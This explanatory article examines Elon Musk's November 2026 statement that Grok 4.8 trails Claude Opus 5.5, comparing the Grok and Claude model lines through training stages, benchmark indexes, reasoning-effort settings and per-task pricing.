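# Elon Musk's November 2026 statement that Grok 4.8 trails Claude Opus 5.5

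## The companies, the models and how they are compared

On 10 November 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X, his social network, that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 4.8 is an AI model that his company SpaceX was still training, and Opus 5.5 is a model from the rival company Anthropic. Musk called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece and predicted that the later Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

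Grok and Claude are families of large language models, programs that take in text (and usually images) and produce text, code or commands. To judge Musk's remark, a reader needs to know where Opus 5.5 stands among Anthropic's models, how far along Grok 4.8 was, and what people in the field mean when they call one model better than another.

### SpaceX and its AI division

Musk founded xAI, which created Grok, in 2023. In 2025 he merged X into it through a share swap, which gave xAI the network's data and a ready audience (Pakistan Today, 2026). SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, when Musk was chief executive of both companies. The combined company was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026), with $1 trillion for the rocket business and $250 billion for xAI, according to people familiar with the deal (Bloomberg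 Government, *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). xAI became SpaceX's AI division and was renamed SpaceXAI.

SpaceX went public four months later. It sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, more than double what Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). Trading began on Nasdaq on 12 June under the ticker SPCX (Gioino, 2026). Since then, shareholders as well as customers have read what Musk writes about Grok. SpaceX also bought Cursor, a startup whose software helps programmers write code. Axios' *Scoop* reported that SpaceX had trained Grok 4.5, its first model after the listing, together with Cursor.

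### Anthropic's Opus and Fable lines

Anthropic sells Claude in several lines. Developers pay by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a word or part of one, and the tokens a model produces cost more than the tokens it is given. In autumn 2026, a million input tokens and a million output tokens cost $2 and $10 respectively on Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026), $4 and $20 on Opus 5.5 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, 2026), and $8 and $40 on Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Haiku is cheaper than Sonnet and is meant for high-volume work. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable but without Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use it.

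Opus was the top of this range until Fable arrived in 2026. For a while, Opus looked as if it might survive only as a backup for the premium models, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 revived the line in July as a model for everyday work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* placed it close to Fable 5 at half the price. Fortune (2026) reported that the company still recommended Fable for more advanced projects, including those that a model may handle alone for days.

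The release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September made the ranking of Anthropic's models unclear for a few weeks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described it as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and called it "the new leading model". A Reuters report, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), repeated the company's description of it as its most powerful model to date. A reader who saw only these descriptions would conclude that Musk had compared Grok with Anthropic's best model.

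When Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8 trails Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's second-strongest public model. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 the day before, and it performs much better than any earlier Anthropic model, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. On 10 November Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, according to the software directory TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Musk had also placed Fable above Opus in September, when he rated Grok 4.7 about level with Opus 5 and expected Grok to reach Fable's class only with version 4.9, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

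### From pretraining to release

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest models have trillions of them. Developers make a model by setting these numbers in stages.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model processes an enormous quantity of text and other data and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the error at that point is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 2.3 when *p* is one tenth. The training program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

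The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good answers so that it learns to respond to requests and keep to a format.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model stops copying examples and attempts tasks itself. If it tries a programming problem eight times and three attempts pass the tests, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the steps in those three more likely. Over many thousands of problems, the model gets better at planning, using tools and checking its own work. Developers differ in how they mix the last two stages and publish little about it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic disclosed training Opus 5 on public and proprietary data, some of it generated by other models, and then fine-tuning it to follow a written set of values. Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count.

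The last step is release, when the developer fixes the parameters, finishes its safety tests, sets a price and opens the model to customers. Running the trained model to produce answers for them is called inference.

Grok 4.8 was undergoing reinforcement learning when Musk wrote about it. By that stage, a model's size and most of its knowledge are fixed, but its skill at long, practical tasks can still change considerably. Musk was therefore making a well-informed forecast about the finished model.

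### Who does the comparing

Developers compile a table of benchmark scores for nearly every release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The developer chooses the tests, the rivals and the conditions, and a single chart can involve many such choices. According to a footnote on Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5, the company ran a test called Frontier-Bench itself, used a particular agent program to operate the model, and averaged the scores over five attempts per task. The older Opus 4.8 took over whenever a safety filter stopped Opus 5 or Fable 5. The choice of rival matters at least as much. SpaceX's AI division launched Grok 4.5 with a chart that put it ahead of Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, but, as Axios pointed out, the company did not claim to beat its competitors' largest and latest models.

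Independent testers run the models themselves, under the same conditions for each, and combine the results into a single index. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes one such index, and the research group Epoch AI publishes another, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both depend on access to the models. For the benchmarks it administers, Epoch AI reports results only for models it can run itself, which excludes any model used only inside the company that made it. Grok 4.8 was such a model on 10 November, so nobody outside SpaceX could test it and compare its score with Musk's opinion.

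Users also compare models by voting on sites such as Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a question, sees two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which only the gap between two ratings matters. A model that leads by *d* points has an expected share of wins of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning about 64 votes in 100. Votes measure tone, clarity and layout well but are poor at catching errors, since few visitors will check a long program or a legal memo before they vote.

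Grading models on real work takes more labor than any other kind of comparison and comes closest to what paying customers want. AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, contains 91 tasks in four simulated business projects, each several weeks long. The model gets a folder of files such as spreadsheets, chat exports and interview transcripts, works offline for up to 500 turns, and submits finished files. Graders check each submission against pass-or-fail criteria, then compare submissions in pairs for depth of analysis and presentation.

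The graders are AI models. Each panel has one from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google, and one judge from the panel decides each verdict. Artificial Analysis uses panels to reduce judges' bias toward models from their own family. Even so, a Claude model decides about a third of the verdicts on both Claude's and Grok's work, and neither panel includes a Grok model.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

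This index is the most convenient way to track Grok and Claude through 2026, because it covers both families and changes to its tests are public. Version 5.0.1, current since November, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce files for long business projects |
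| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out office workflows across simulated apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions from long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change the code of open-source projects |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete tasks at a command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Complete scientific tasks at a command line |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve 40 difficult physics problems |
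| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recall facts (10%) without making them up (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 hard questions of reasoning and knowledge |

The index is the weighted average of the nine results, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the results are success rates. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5 and adds 7.5 points to the index. A lead of 100 Elo points, which is a clear difference when two models are compared directly, adds only 0.75 points. The tests are mostly text-based and in English. Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately.

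An average can hide a lot. Take two invented models:

| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 80 | 35 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 55 | 45 | 80 | 60 | 60 |

A and B tie at 60, but a software company would want A and a physics laboratory would want B. Real models can be just as uneven. Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 in knowledge work but only 13.0 in science. Opus 5 and Fable 5 finished one point apart on the index in July, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* found Opus 5 weaker at recalling facts and more prone to inventing them.

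Scores also go out of date because the tests change. Artificial Analysis has used nine versions of the index since January 2026, as it replaced tests, reweighted them or improved the grading. In version 5.0, which appeared in October, tests that were new or had replaced an older edition made up half of the total weight. Opus 4.8 at its highest setting scored 61 on version 4.0, according to a Chinese mirror of the ranking, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 56 on version 4.1, in June, although the model had not changed.

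Comparing two models' scores from different versions of the index is misleading in the same way. Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists its stronger successor at 58 on version 4.3.2, where it ranked first. Comparing these scores directly would suggest that Anthropic's newer model was worse. Raschka keeps the versions on separate cards for this reason, and leaves a model's 5.0 score blank when only an older one exists.

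Scores also depend on effort, a setting on most leading models that controls how much they reason before they answer. Opus 5 has five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and more reasoning uses more tokens, which costs more. On version 4.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 57 at medium, 59 at high and 60 at xhigh, according to figures that lmlearning.cn reproduced. Only one point separated GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at the top of the same list, so the choice of setting could reverse their order. The Decoder warned that a higher setting on Opus 5 can cost more and perform worse.

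Rankings usually show each model at or near its highest reasoning setting. Opus 5.5 at "max" generated 260 million tokens during the index tests, compared with a median of 88 million for comparable models. Opus 5 also earned its July score at "max", but its default is the lower "high" setting, so customers who don't change it get less reasoning per answer than the model used in the ranking tests.

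## August 2025 to spring 2026: Musk's early comparisons of Grok with its rivals

Developers can also raise a model's scores by running several copies of it on the same problem. xAI sold a product that did this, Grok 4 Heavy. On 7 August 2025, a few hours after OpenAI released GPT-5, Musk wrote on X that "Grok 4 Heavy was smarter 2 weeks ago than GPT5 is now", adding that Heavy was "already a lot better". Neither company responded to Fox Business' request for comment for its article *Musk jabs at OpenAI, says Grok 4 Heavy 'smarter 2 weeks ago'*.

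### Grok 4 Heavy and GPT-5

xAI had launched Grok 4 four weeks before, on 9 July. Musk described it at the launch as "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world* (2025). The standard version cost $30 a month and Heavy cost $300.

Heavy runs several copies of the model independently on the same task, then compares their outputs. If each copy solves a given problem 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of four copies solves it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The real gain is smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and the system still has to identify the right answer. In xAI's own tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions, Grok 4 scored 38.6% with tools such as web search, and Heavy scored 44.4%. The closest rival, a Google Gemini model,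 scored 26.9%, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*.

Musk's post, as Fox Business quoted it, contained no test result. The best evidence for its claim came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported that Grok 4 solved about 16% of them and GPT-5 solved 9.9%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, had confirmed Grok's result on puzzles that xAI had never seen. But Grok cost $2 to $4 per puzzle, compared with $0.73 for GPT-5, and the model on the leaderboard was the standard Grok 4, not Heavy. The Decoder also cautioned that a lead on this one benchmark did not make Grok the better model overall.

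User reviews gave Musk less support. Alex Olteanu, an editor at the education platform DataCamp, told Scientific American that Grok 4 was strong at mathematics and programming but fell short when analysing a 170-page PDF. Some users found that it made simple coding mistakes that Claude and Gemini avoided, while others thought it merely had different strengths. All of these reviews came before GPT-5's release, so they could not compare the two models.

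GPT-5 was slightly ahead in broader tests. The table combines the ARC Prize results with rankings from *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests* by Tom's Guide.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Unfamiliar puzzles | 9.9% | About 16% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Easier puzzles of the same kind | 65.7% | About 68% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Average of eight tests | 69 | 68 |
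| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Users' votes | First | Behind GPT-5 |
| LiveBench | 21 tasks with checkable answers | First | Behind GPT-5 |
| SimpleBench | Everyday reasoning and trick questions | Fifth | Ahead of GPT-5 |

These scores come from a much older version of the index and cannot be compared with those of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), the tester's announcement, gave GPT-5 a score of 68 at its "high" setting and called that a new record, whereas Tom's Guide gave 69. By either figure, GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 was tiny. Its score also depended heavily on its settings, and was only 44 at "minimal".

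None of these results settles Musk's claim, which was about Heavy. Few outsiders could test Heavy properly because xAI offered no API for it, so testers' programs could not send it questions automatically. xAI paid Epoch AI to assess Grok 4's mathematics, but Epoch AI kept control of the text. xAI had announced that Heavy scored 62% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of written proofs, but its own staff had graded the answers. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, the reviewer read Heavy's best attempts at the two hardest problems and found an error in each. One proof relied on a step that holds only for a finite number of points, but the problem involved infinitely many. The reviewer still judged Heavy's proof-writing at least comparable to that of Google's best system, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

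In October 2025, Epoch AI compared Deep Think and Heavy directly with an OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, the version of GPT-5 that uses the most computing power on each answer. Epoch AI typed 48 research-level mathematics problems into the companies' web apps and graded the answers by hand. GPT-5 Pro solved six (13%), Deep Think solved five, and Heavy solved fewer than either, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems, which might have helped its model. However, of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once in two runs, five were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

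Musk may well have been right in a narrow sense. Standard Grok 4 was about a point behind GPT-5 on the broadest index, and Heavy was better than standard Grok 4, so Heavy could plausibly have beaten ordinary GPT-5 on many hard problems. But Heavy was a $300-a-month team of agents, while ordinary GPT-5 was a single model that OpenAI was giving to 700 million users. GPT-5 Pro was the fairer comparison, and Heavy did worse than it in Epoch AI's test. Nobody outside xAI could go back and check how smart Heavy had been "2 weeks ago".

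### The praise of Opus 4.5

Grok kept improving through the autumn. A reasoning version of Grok 4.1 ranked second on LMArena's text leaderboard with an Elo rating of 1481, which Musk called "not bad for now", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grok's 1481 ELO 'Not Bad For Now'*. The standard version came third with 1462. With a 19-point gap, users would prefer the reasoning version about 53 times in 100, so the extra reasoning made little difference to voters.

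Musk's next notable comparison, on 10 December 2025, was much kinder to a competitor. He wrote that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was "outstanding" and that the company was doing "particularly excellent work at the pretraining level", in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *‘Claude Opus 4.5 Is Outstanding’* (2025). He had therefore already praised one Claude model before he praised Opus 5.5 in November 2026. The earlier praise was well founded, since Opus 4.5 ranked second on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in January 2026, two points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

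Musk qualified this by adding that Grok "wins when applied to logic" that was missing from Opus's pretraining, and that software is "just logic at scale". The distinction makes sense, because a model that has processed thousands of similar programs can often handle a familiar task by adapting what it has absorbed, and only unfamiliar tasks show how well it reasons. In July 2025 Grok led on ARC-AGI-2, a test of that kind, scoring 15.9% to the 8.6% of its closest competitor, Claude Opus 4, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. But Opus 4.5 was newer and stronger than Opus 4, so the July result could not show that Grok was still ahead in December.

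Musk gave the example of Tesla's chip design team. According to LatestLY's paraphrase, the team preferred Grok even after he had asked its engineers to try Opus. Chip design is a reasonable place to look for such an advantage, because companies keep much of the work secret and little of it can have reached Anthropic's training data. But these engineers work for Grok's owner, and nobody outside Tesla has seen the comparison.

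Reports about other engineers at Musk's companies point the other way. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported in April that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Some of the people developing Grok were writing code with Claude. Electrek (2026) reported in July that, according to four people familiar with the matter, Tesla engineers broadly preferred Claude for everyday development, even though Tesla had been testing early versions of Grok for months with help from Grok's product lead. Musk may still have been right about the chip designers, since a small specialist team can easily differ from its colleagues. But their preference is poor evidence about programming in general, and Musk's line about software encourages readers to treat it as such evidence.

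### The "weak sauce" post

On 17 February 2026 Musk called Grok's rivals "weak sauce" over their answers to a political question. Asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok 4.20 had answered "No", while some other systems had called the matter complex or in need of nuance. Musk presented Grok as the only AI that did not equivocate, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*. He was not judging how capable the rivals were, so the remark did not reverse the praise from December.

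Musk apparently thought Opus 4.5 was outstanding but disliked how it handled politics. Those views are consistent, because a model's short answer to a disputed question reflects how its developer trained it to respond and has little to do with how well it writes software or solves problems.

The example was weak evidence. One user replied that Claude Opus 4.6 had given the most factual and balanced response. Another, Andy Bloch, accused Musk of manipulating Grok to get the answer he wanted, and posted a different answer that the current version had just given him. Chatbot answers usually involve some randomness, and they also depend on the wording of the question and any earlier instructions, so a screenshot of one reply proves very little.

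### Grok 4.3 and its flawed base model

Musk was less satisfied with Grok than the February post implied. That month The Information reported that he was dissatisfied with its progress, and two more of xAI's co-founders left: Tony Wu, who had led the work on reasoning, and Jimmy Ba, whose research had been critical to Grok's development. Ba resigned amid reported tensions over demands to improve the model's performance, according to Electrek (2026). In March Musk admitted that xAI was "not built right". Only two co-founders remained then, and both had left by the end of the month, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Grok 4.5接近Opus，每月发一个新模型，AI圈要变天？*.

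Musk's public comparisons in April 2026 were hard to reconcile. On April 3, the blog of Basenor, a Tesla accessories shop, reported in *Grok Is Getting Faster and Smarter Every Week, Musk Says* (2026) that an early test version of Grok had already outperformed Claude Opus. The claim deserves little weight because it is in the blog's own words and gives no benchmark or version of Opus. Two weeks later, Musk wrote that xAI had "a lot of catching up to do" and was at most half the age of its main competitors, according to Basenor's *Elon Musk* (2026). The age comparison is true of OpenAI, founded in 2015, but not quite of Anthropic, founded in 2021, only two years before xAI.

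Grok 4.3 appeared during the same month, first as a test version for subscribers and later through an API for developers. It cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $6 for Grok 4.2 at its API launch, according to *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*. The price doubled for requests of more than 200,000 input tokens.

Grok 4.3 had about 0.5 trillion parameters. Its developers built it on V8, a base model (one that has only been through pretraining). TMTPost reported that Musk later said V8, which finished training in December 2025, had a great many basic flaws. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* attributes the flaws to the quality, coverage and proportions of the training data.

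A model learns errors from poor-quality data and learns nothing about subjects the data leaves out. The proportions of the data also matter, because pretraining lowers the average error over all the tokens. If code makes up 5% of the tokens and ordinary web text 50%, a given improvement on code lowers that average only a tenth as much as the same improvement on web text, so training will tend to favor web text. Later training stages can repair only some of these problems.

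In his December post, Musk singled out Anthropic's pretraining for praise. V8 finished training that same month, and its pretraining data turned out to be its weakest area. It is unclear whether Musk already knew this.

Musk had also admitted to lagging behind in coding, according to Machine Heart. In spring, SpaceX's AI division introduced Grok Build, a command-line agent that reads, changes and tests code. It ran on a separate model that could take in 256,000 tokens at a time, which Machine Heart considered modest compared with its competitors and a possible bottleneck on large projects.

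V9, a new base model with about 1.5 trillion parameters, replaced V8, which had about 0.5 trillion. According to Coinlive, its developers also cleaned the data more thoroughly, changed their training methods and adapted the model to Nvidia's Blackwell chips; V8 had run on the older Hopper chips. They then added a large amount of data from Cursor on how programmers write and correct code. The first public model built on V9 was Grok 4.5, which Axios reported on 8 July 2026. Musk planned to release the 0.5-trillion-parameter model openly by the end of the year, so that developers could run and modify it themselves.

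## June to August 2026: Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 come close to Claude Opus

On 28 June 2026 Musk wrote that the coming Grok 4.5 was "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus". Anthropic's newest Opus was then 4.8. When SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", according to Axios. Developers could use the model the same day, so outsiders could check his claim properly, which they could never do for Grok 4 Heavy.

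### Grok 4.5 and the data from Cursor

SpaceX had been working towards this release since spring. In April it obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. SpaceX decided to buy, but the deal had apparently not closed by 8 July, when the journalist Martin Peers still called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary" in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. By then the two companies had trained a model together.

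They started from V9, the new base model with about 1.5 trillion parameters. V9 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it has many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token. Running it therefore takes much less computation than its size suggests, which may help explain the low price.

After pretraining, the developers continued training V9 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* Published code mostly shows the finished program, while records from a code editor can also show what the programmer asked for, what the AI agent tried and how they fixed it together. Musk wrote that more of this data was coming, in a post reproduced in Backlist's *Grok foundation model V9-Medium (1.5T) has finished training*.

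In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt, because the training program has no better attempt to favor. The developers therefore designed many problems that even leading models fail, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Engineers specified each problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the practice environment around it. The training covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, and attempts at some of them ran for hours, according to the news site NeuronFeed.

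The partnership also led to an awkward mistake when an old copy of Cursor's code got into Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark. To its credit, Cursor disclosed this, said it couldn't tell how large the advantage was, and left the benchmark out of the launch results. Still, because Cursor now helps build Grok, Grok's later scores on CursorBench deserve less weight than results from outsiders.

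### How Grok 4.5 compared with Opus 4.8

The launch figures supported Musk's description fairly well. The scores in the table come from Handy AI's newsletter article *Model Drop*, except for the SWE-Marathon result, which comes from NeuronFeed.

| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks at a command line | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office workflows | 51.4% | 48.5% |
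| SWE-Marathon | Finish programming jobs that take hours | 29% | 26% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix problems in existing software | 64.7% | 69.2% |

Grok 4.5's July lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon did not hold up in August, when SpaceX's AI division reported results on a newer version of the test. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives Grok 4.5 a score of 29.4% and Opus 4.8 a score of 48.8%. Opus's score had nearly doubled since July, while Grok's had barely changed. In the August tests, each rival model ran in its own developer's agent program, which may explain part of Opus's gain. If so, Grok's July lead was partly due to how the testers had set up Opus.

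Handy AI reported that Grok 4.5 similarly scored 62% at launch on DeepSWE, another programming test, but only 53% on a more neutral version.

Independent tests put Grok 4.5 just below Opus 4.8. Grok scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and ranked fourth behind Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth*, 2026). Opus scored 56 at its "max" setting, while Grok was tested at "high", its highest setting (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). On GDPval-AA, which compares documents that models produce for tasks from many occupations, Grok had an Elo rating of 1543 and Opus 1600, so Grok would be expected to win about 42 of 100 comparisons with Opus.

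Gaining 16 points over Grok 4.3 and leaving a gap of two points was remarkable, and "Opus-class" was a fair description. "Perhaps exceeding Opus" was true only on particular tests.

The larger model also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions and calculates a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Grok's rate rose from 25% in version 4.3 to 54% in version 4.5, while its accuracy rose from 35% to 52%. Out of 100 questions, Grok 4.3 got 35 right and 16 wrong and declined 49, while Grok 4.5 got 52 right and 26 wrong and declined 22.

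Programmers' early reports were good, with reservations. GitHub (2026), which added the model to its coding assistant in late July, found it strong at command-line work and at running several tools in parallel. The software engineer Addy Osmani described his results with it as "not flawless".

### Opus 5 moves the target

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, 16 days after Grok 4.5. Opus 5 cost the same as Opus 4.8 but scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, five points higher than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). On GDPval-AA it led Grok 4.5 by more than 300 Elo points, enough to win about 87 of 100 comparisons between the two. A customer who read that Grok was "Opus-class" in early July and bought it for office work would have had a model well behind the current Opus by the end of the month.

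Opus 5 also weakened Musk's argument from December that Grok is better at logic a model has not learned in pretraining. Grok 4 led on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in July 2025, but a year later Anthropic reported that Opus 5 scored three times as high as the next-best model on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to that test.

Like Grok 4.5, Opus 5 hallucinated often on factual recall questions. Its hallucination rate was 50%, up 14 points from Opus 4.8, because it answered more often when it was uncertain.

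### Grok 4.6 and the two indexes

SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, five weeks after Grok 4.5. A new base model would have taken much longer, so the developers kept the 1.5-trillion-parameter model and improved its later training stages. They ran the supplementary training for longer and with better data, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). They then used Grok 4.5 to write new worked examples for supervised fine-tuning and removed the faulty ones with model-based checks. The reinforcement learning that followed covered office work, programming, web development and computer-aided design.

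Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one point behind Fable 5 and two behind Opus 5. Opus 5 had also scored 61 in July, but apparently on an older version of the index, since the scores of Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Opus 5 had all risen by two points by 12 August.

The launch post's table compared Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, but left out Opus 5, although it had been on sale for 19 days and ranked first. The longer model card, published the same day, included Opus 5, often in first place.

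Grok and Opus tied at 59 on the same tester's Agentic Index, which measures only whether a model can finish a job by using tools over many steps. The Intelligence Index also includes questions about facts, science and physics. Multi-step tool use is closer to what a company wants from an AI agent, and Grok's best results were in this kind of work.

Grok and Opus 5 tied on average but had different strengths. Opus 5 led by 96 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which means it would win about 63 comparisons in 100. On a test that simulates a bank's customer service, Grok scored 50.7%, ahead of Opus 5 and behind only the Chinese model Qwen3.8 Max, at 51.3%. They were nearly level on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, where Grok scored 88.4% and Opus 5 scored 89%.

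The effort settings favored Opus. Grok 4.6 has four effort levels, from "low" to "xhigh", according to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business. The website GMagazine reported that "high" is the default. The launch table lists Grok's score of 61 under "high", one level below its maximum. Opus 5 scored 63 at "max", two levels above its default.

A higher setting would probably not have raised Grok's scores much. Going from high to xhigh added 1.1 points on DeepSWE, 0.9 on CursorBench and 0.6 on a design test called CADBench, according to the SpaceXAI model card. The exception was circuit design, where Grok gained seven points.

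Lowering the effort made a much bigger difference to Opus 5. On AA-Briefcase, the test built on long office projects, its Elo rating was 1720 at max, 1606 at high and 1470 at medium, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Grok 4.6 had 1577 at high. With both models at high, their default setting, Opus would therefore have won about 54 comparisons in 100. At max, it would have won nearly 70 against Grok at high.

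The press treated Grok 4.6 as a comeback. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* placed SpaceX among the elite again, but portfolio manager John Belton told Axios, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic". Musk was already promising that Grok 4.7 would exceed all current models within weeks.

### What a job costs

Grok's clearest advantage was its price. Both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cost $5 and $25. Take a job with one million tokens in and 200,000 out:

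- Grok: 1 × $2 + 0.2 × $6 = $3.20
- Opus: 1 × $5 + 0.2 × $25 = $10.00

Opus costs about three times as much if each request has at most 200,000 input tokens. Grok 4.5's prices double to $4 and $12 for longer requests, so the Grok bill would be $6.40 if every request exceeded that limit.

Real agent work differs from this example because an agent sends the whole history of its task back to the model at every turn, so most of the input is text that the model has already processed. Developers store that text in a cache and charge less for it. Cached tokens cost $0.50 per million for both Grok 4.6 and Opus 5, so Grok has no price advantage on them. Output is also a small share of the total tokens. On the tests of a later version of the Intelligence Index, Grok 4.6 produced fewer than two output tokens per 100 input tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*.

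If 900,000 of the million input tokens come from the cache and the model writes only 20,000 tokens, Grok 4.6 costs $0.77: $0.20 for the new input, $0.45 for the cached input and $0.12 for the output. Opus 5 costs $1.45 ($0.50, $0.45 and $0.50), plus a small surcharge for storing text in the cache, so it is now less than twice as expensive as Grok.

The two models usually use different numbers of tokens, which neither example accounts for. Grok 4.5 wrote about 14,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, over 60% fewer than Opus 4.8, so Opus must have written more than 35,000. At list prices, that output costs about 8 cents for Grok and at least 87 cents for Opus, because Grok has both a lower price per token and shorter answers.

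Measured costs per task include all of these effects. The last row below uses version 5 of the index, which has harder and longer tasks. The Opus figure in that row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*.

| Comparison | Grok | Opus | Opus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million tokens in, 200,000 out | $3.20 | $10.00 | 3.1 times as much |
| Mostly cached input, 20,000 out | $0.77 | $1.45 | 1.9 times |
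| Index task: Grok 4.5 (high), Opus 4.8 (max) | $0.31 | $1.80 | 5.8 times |
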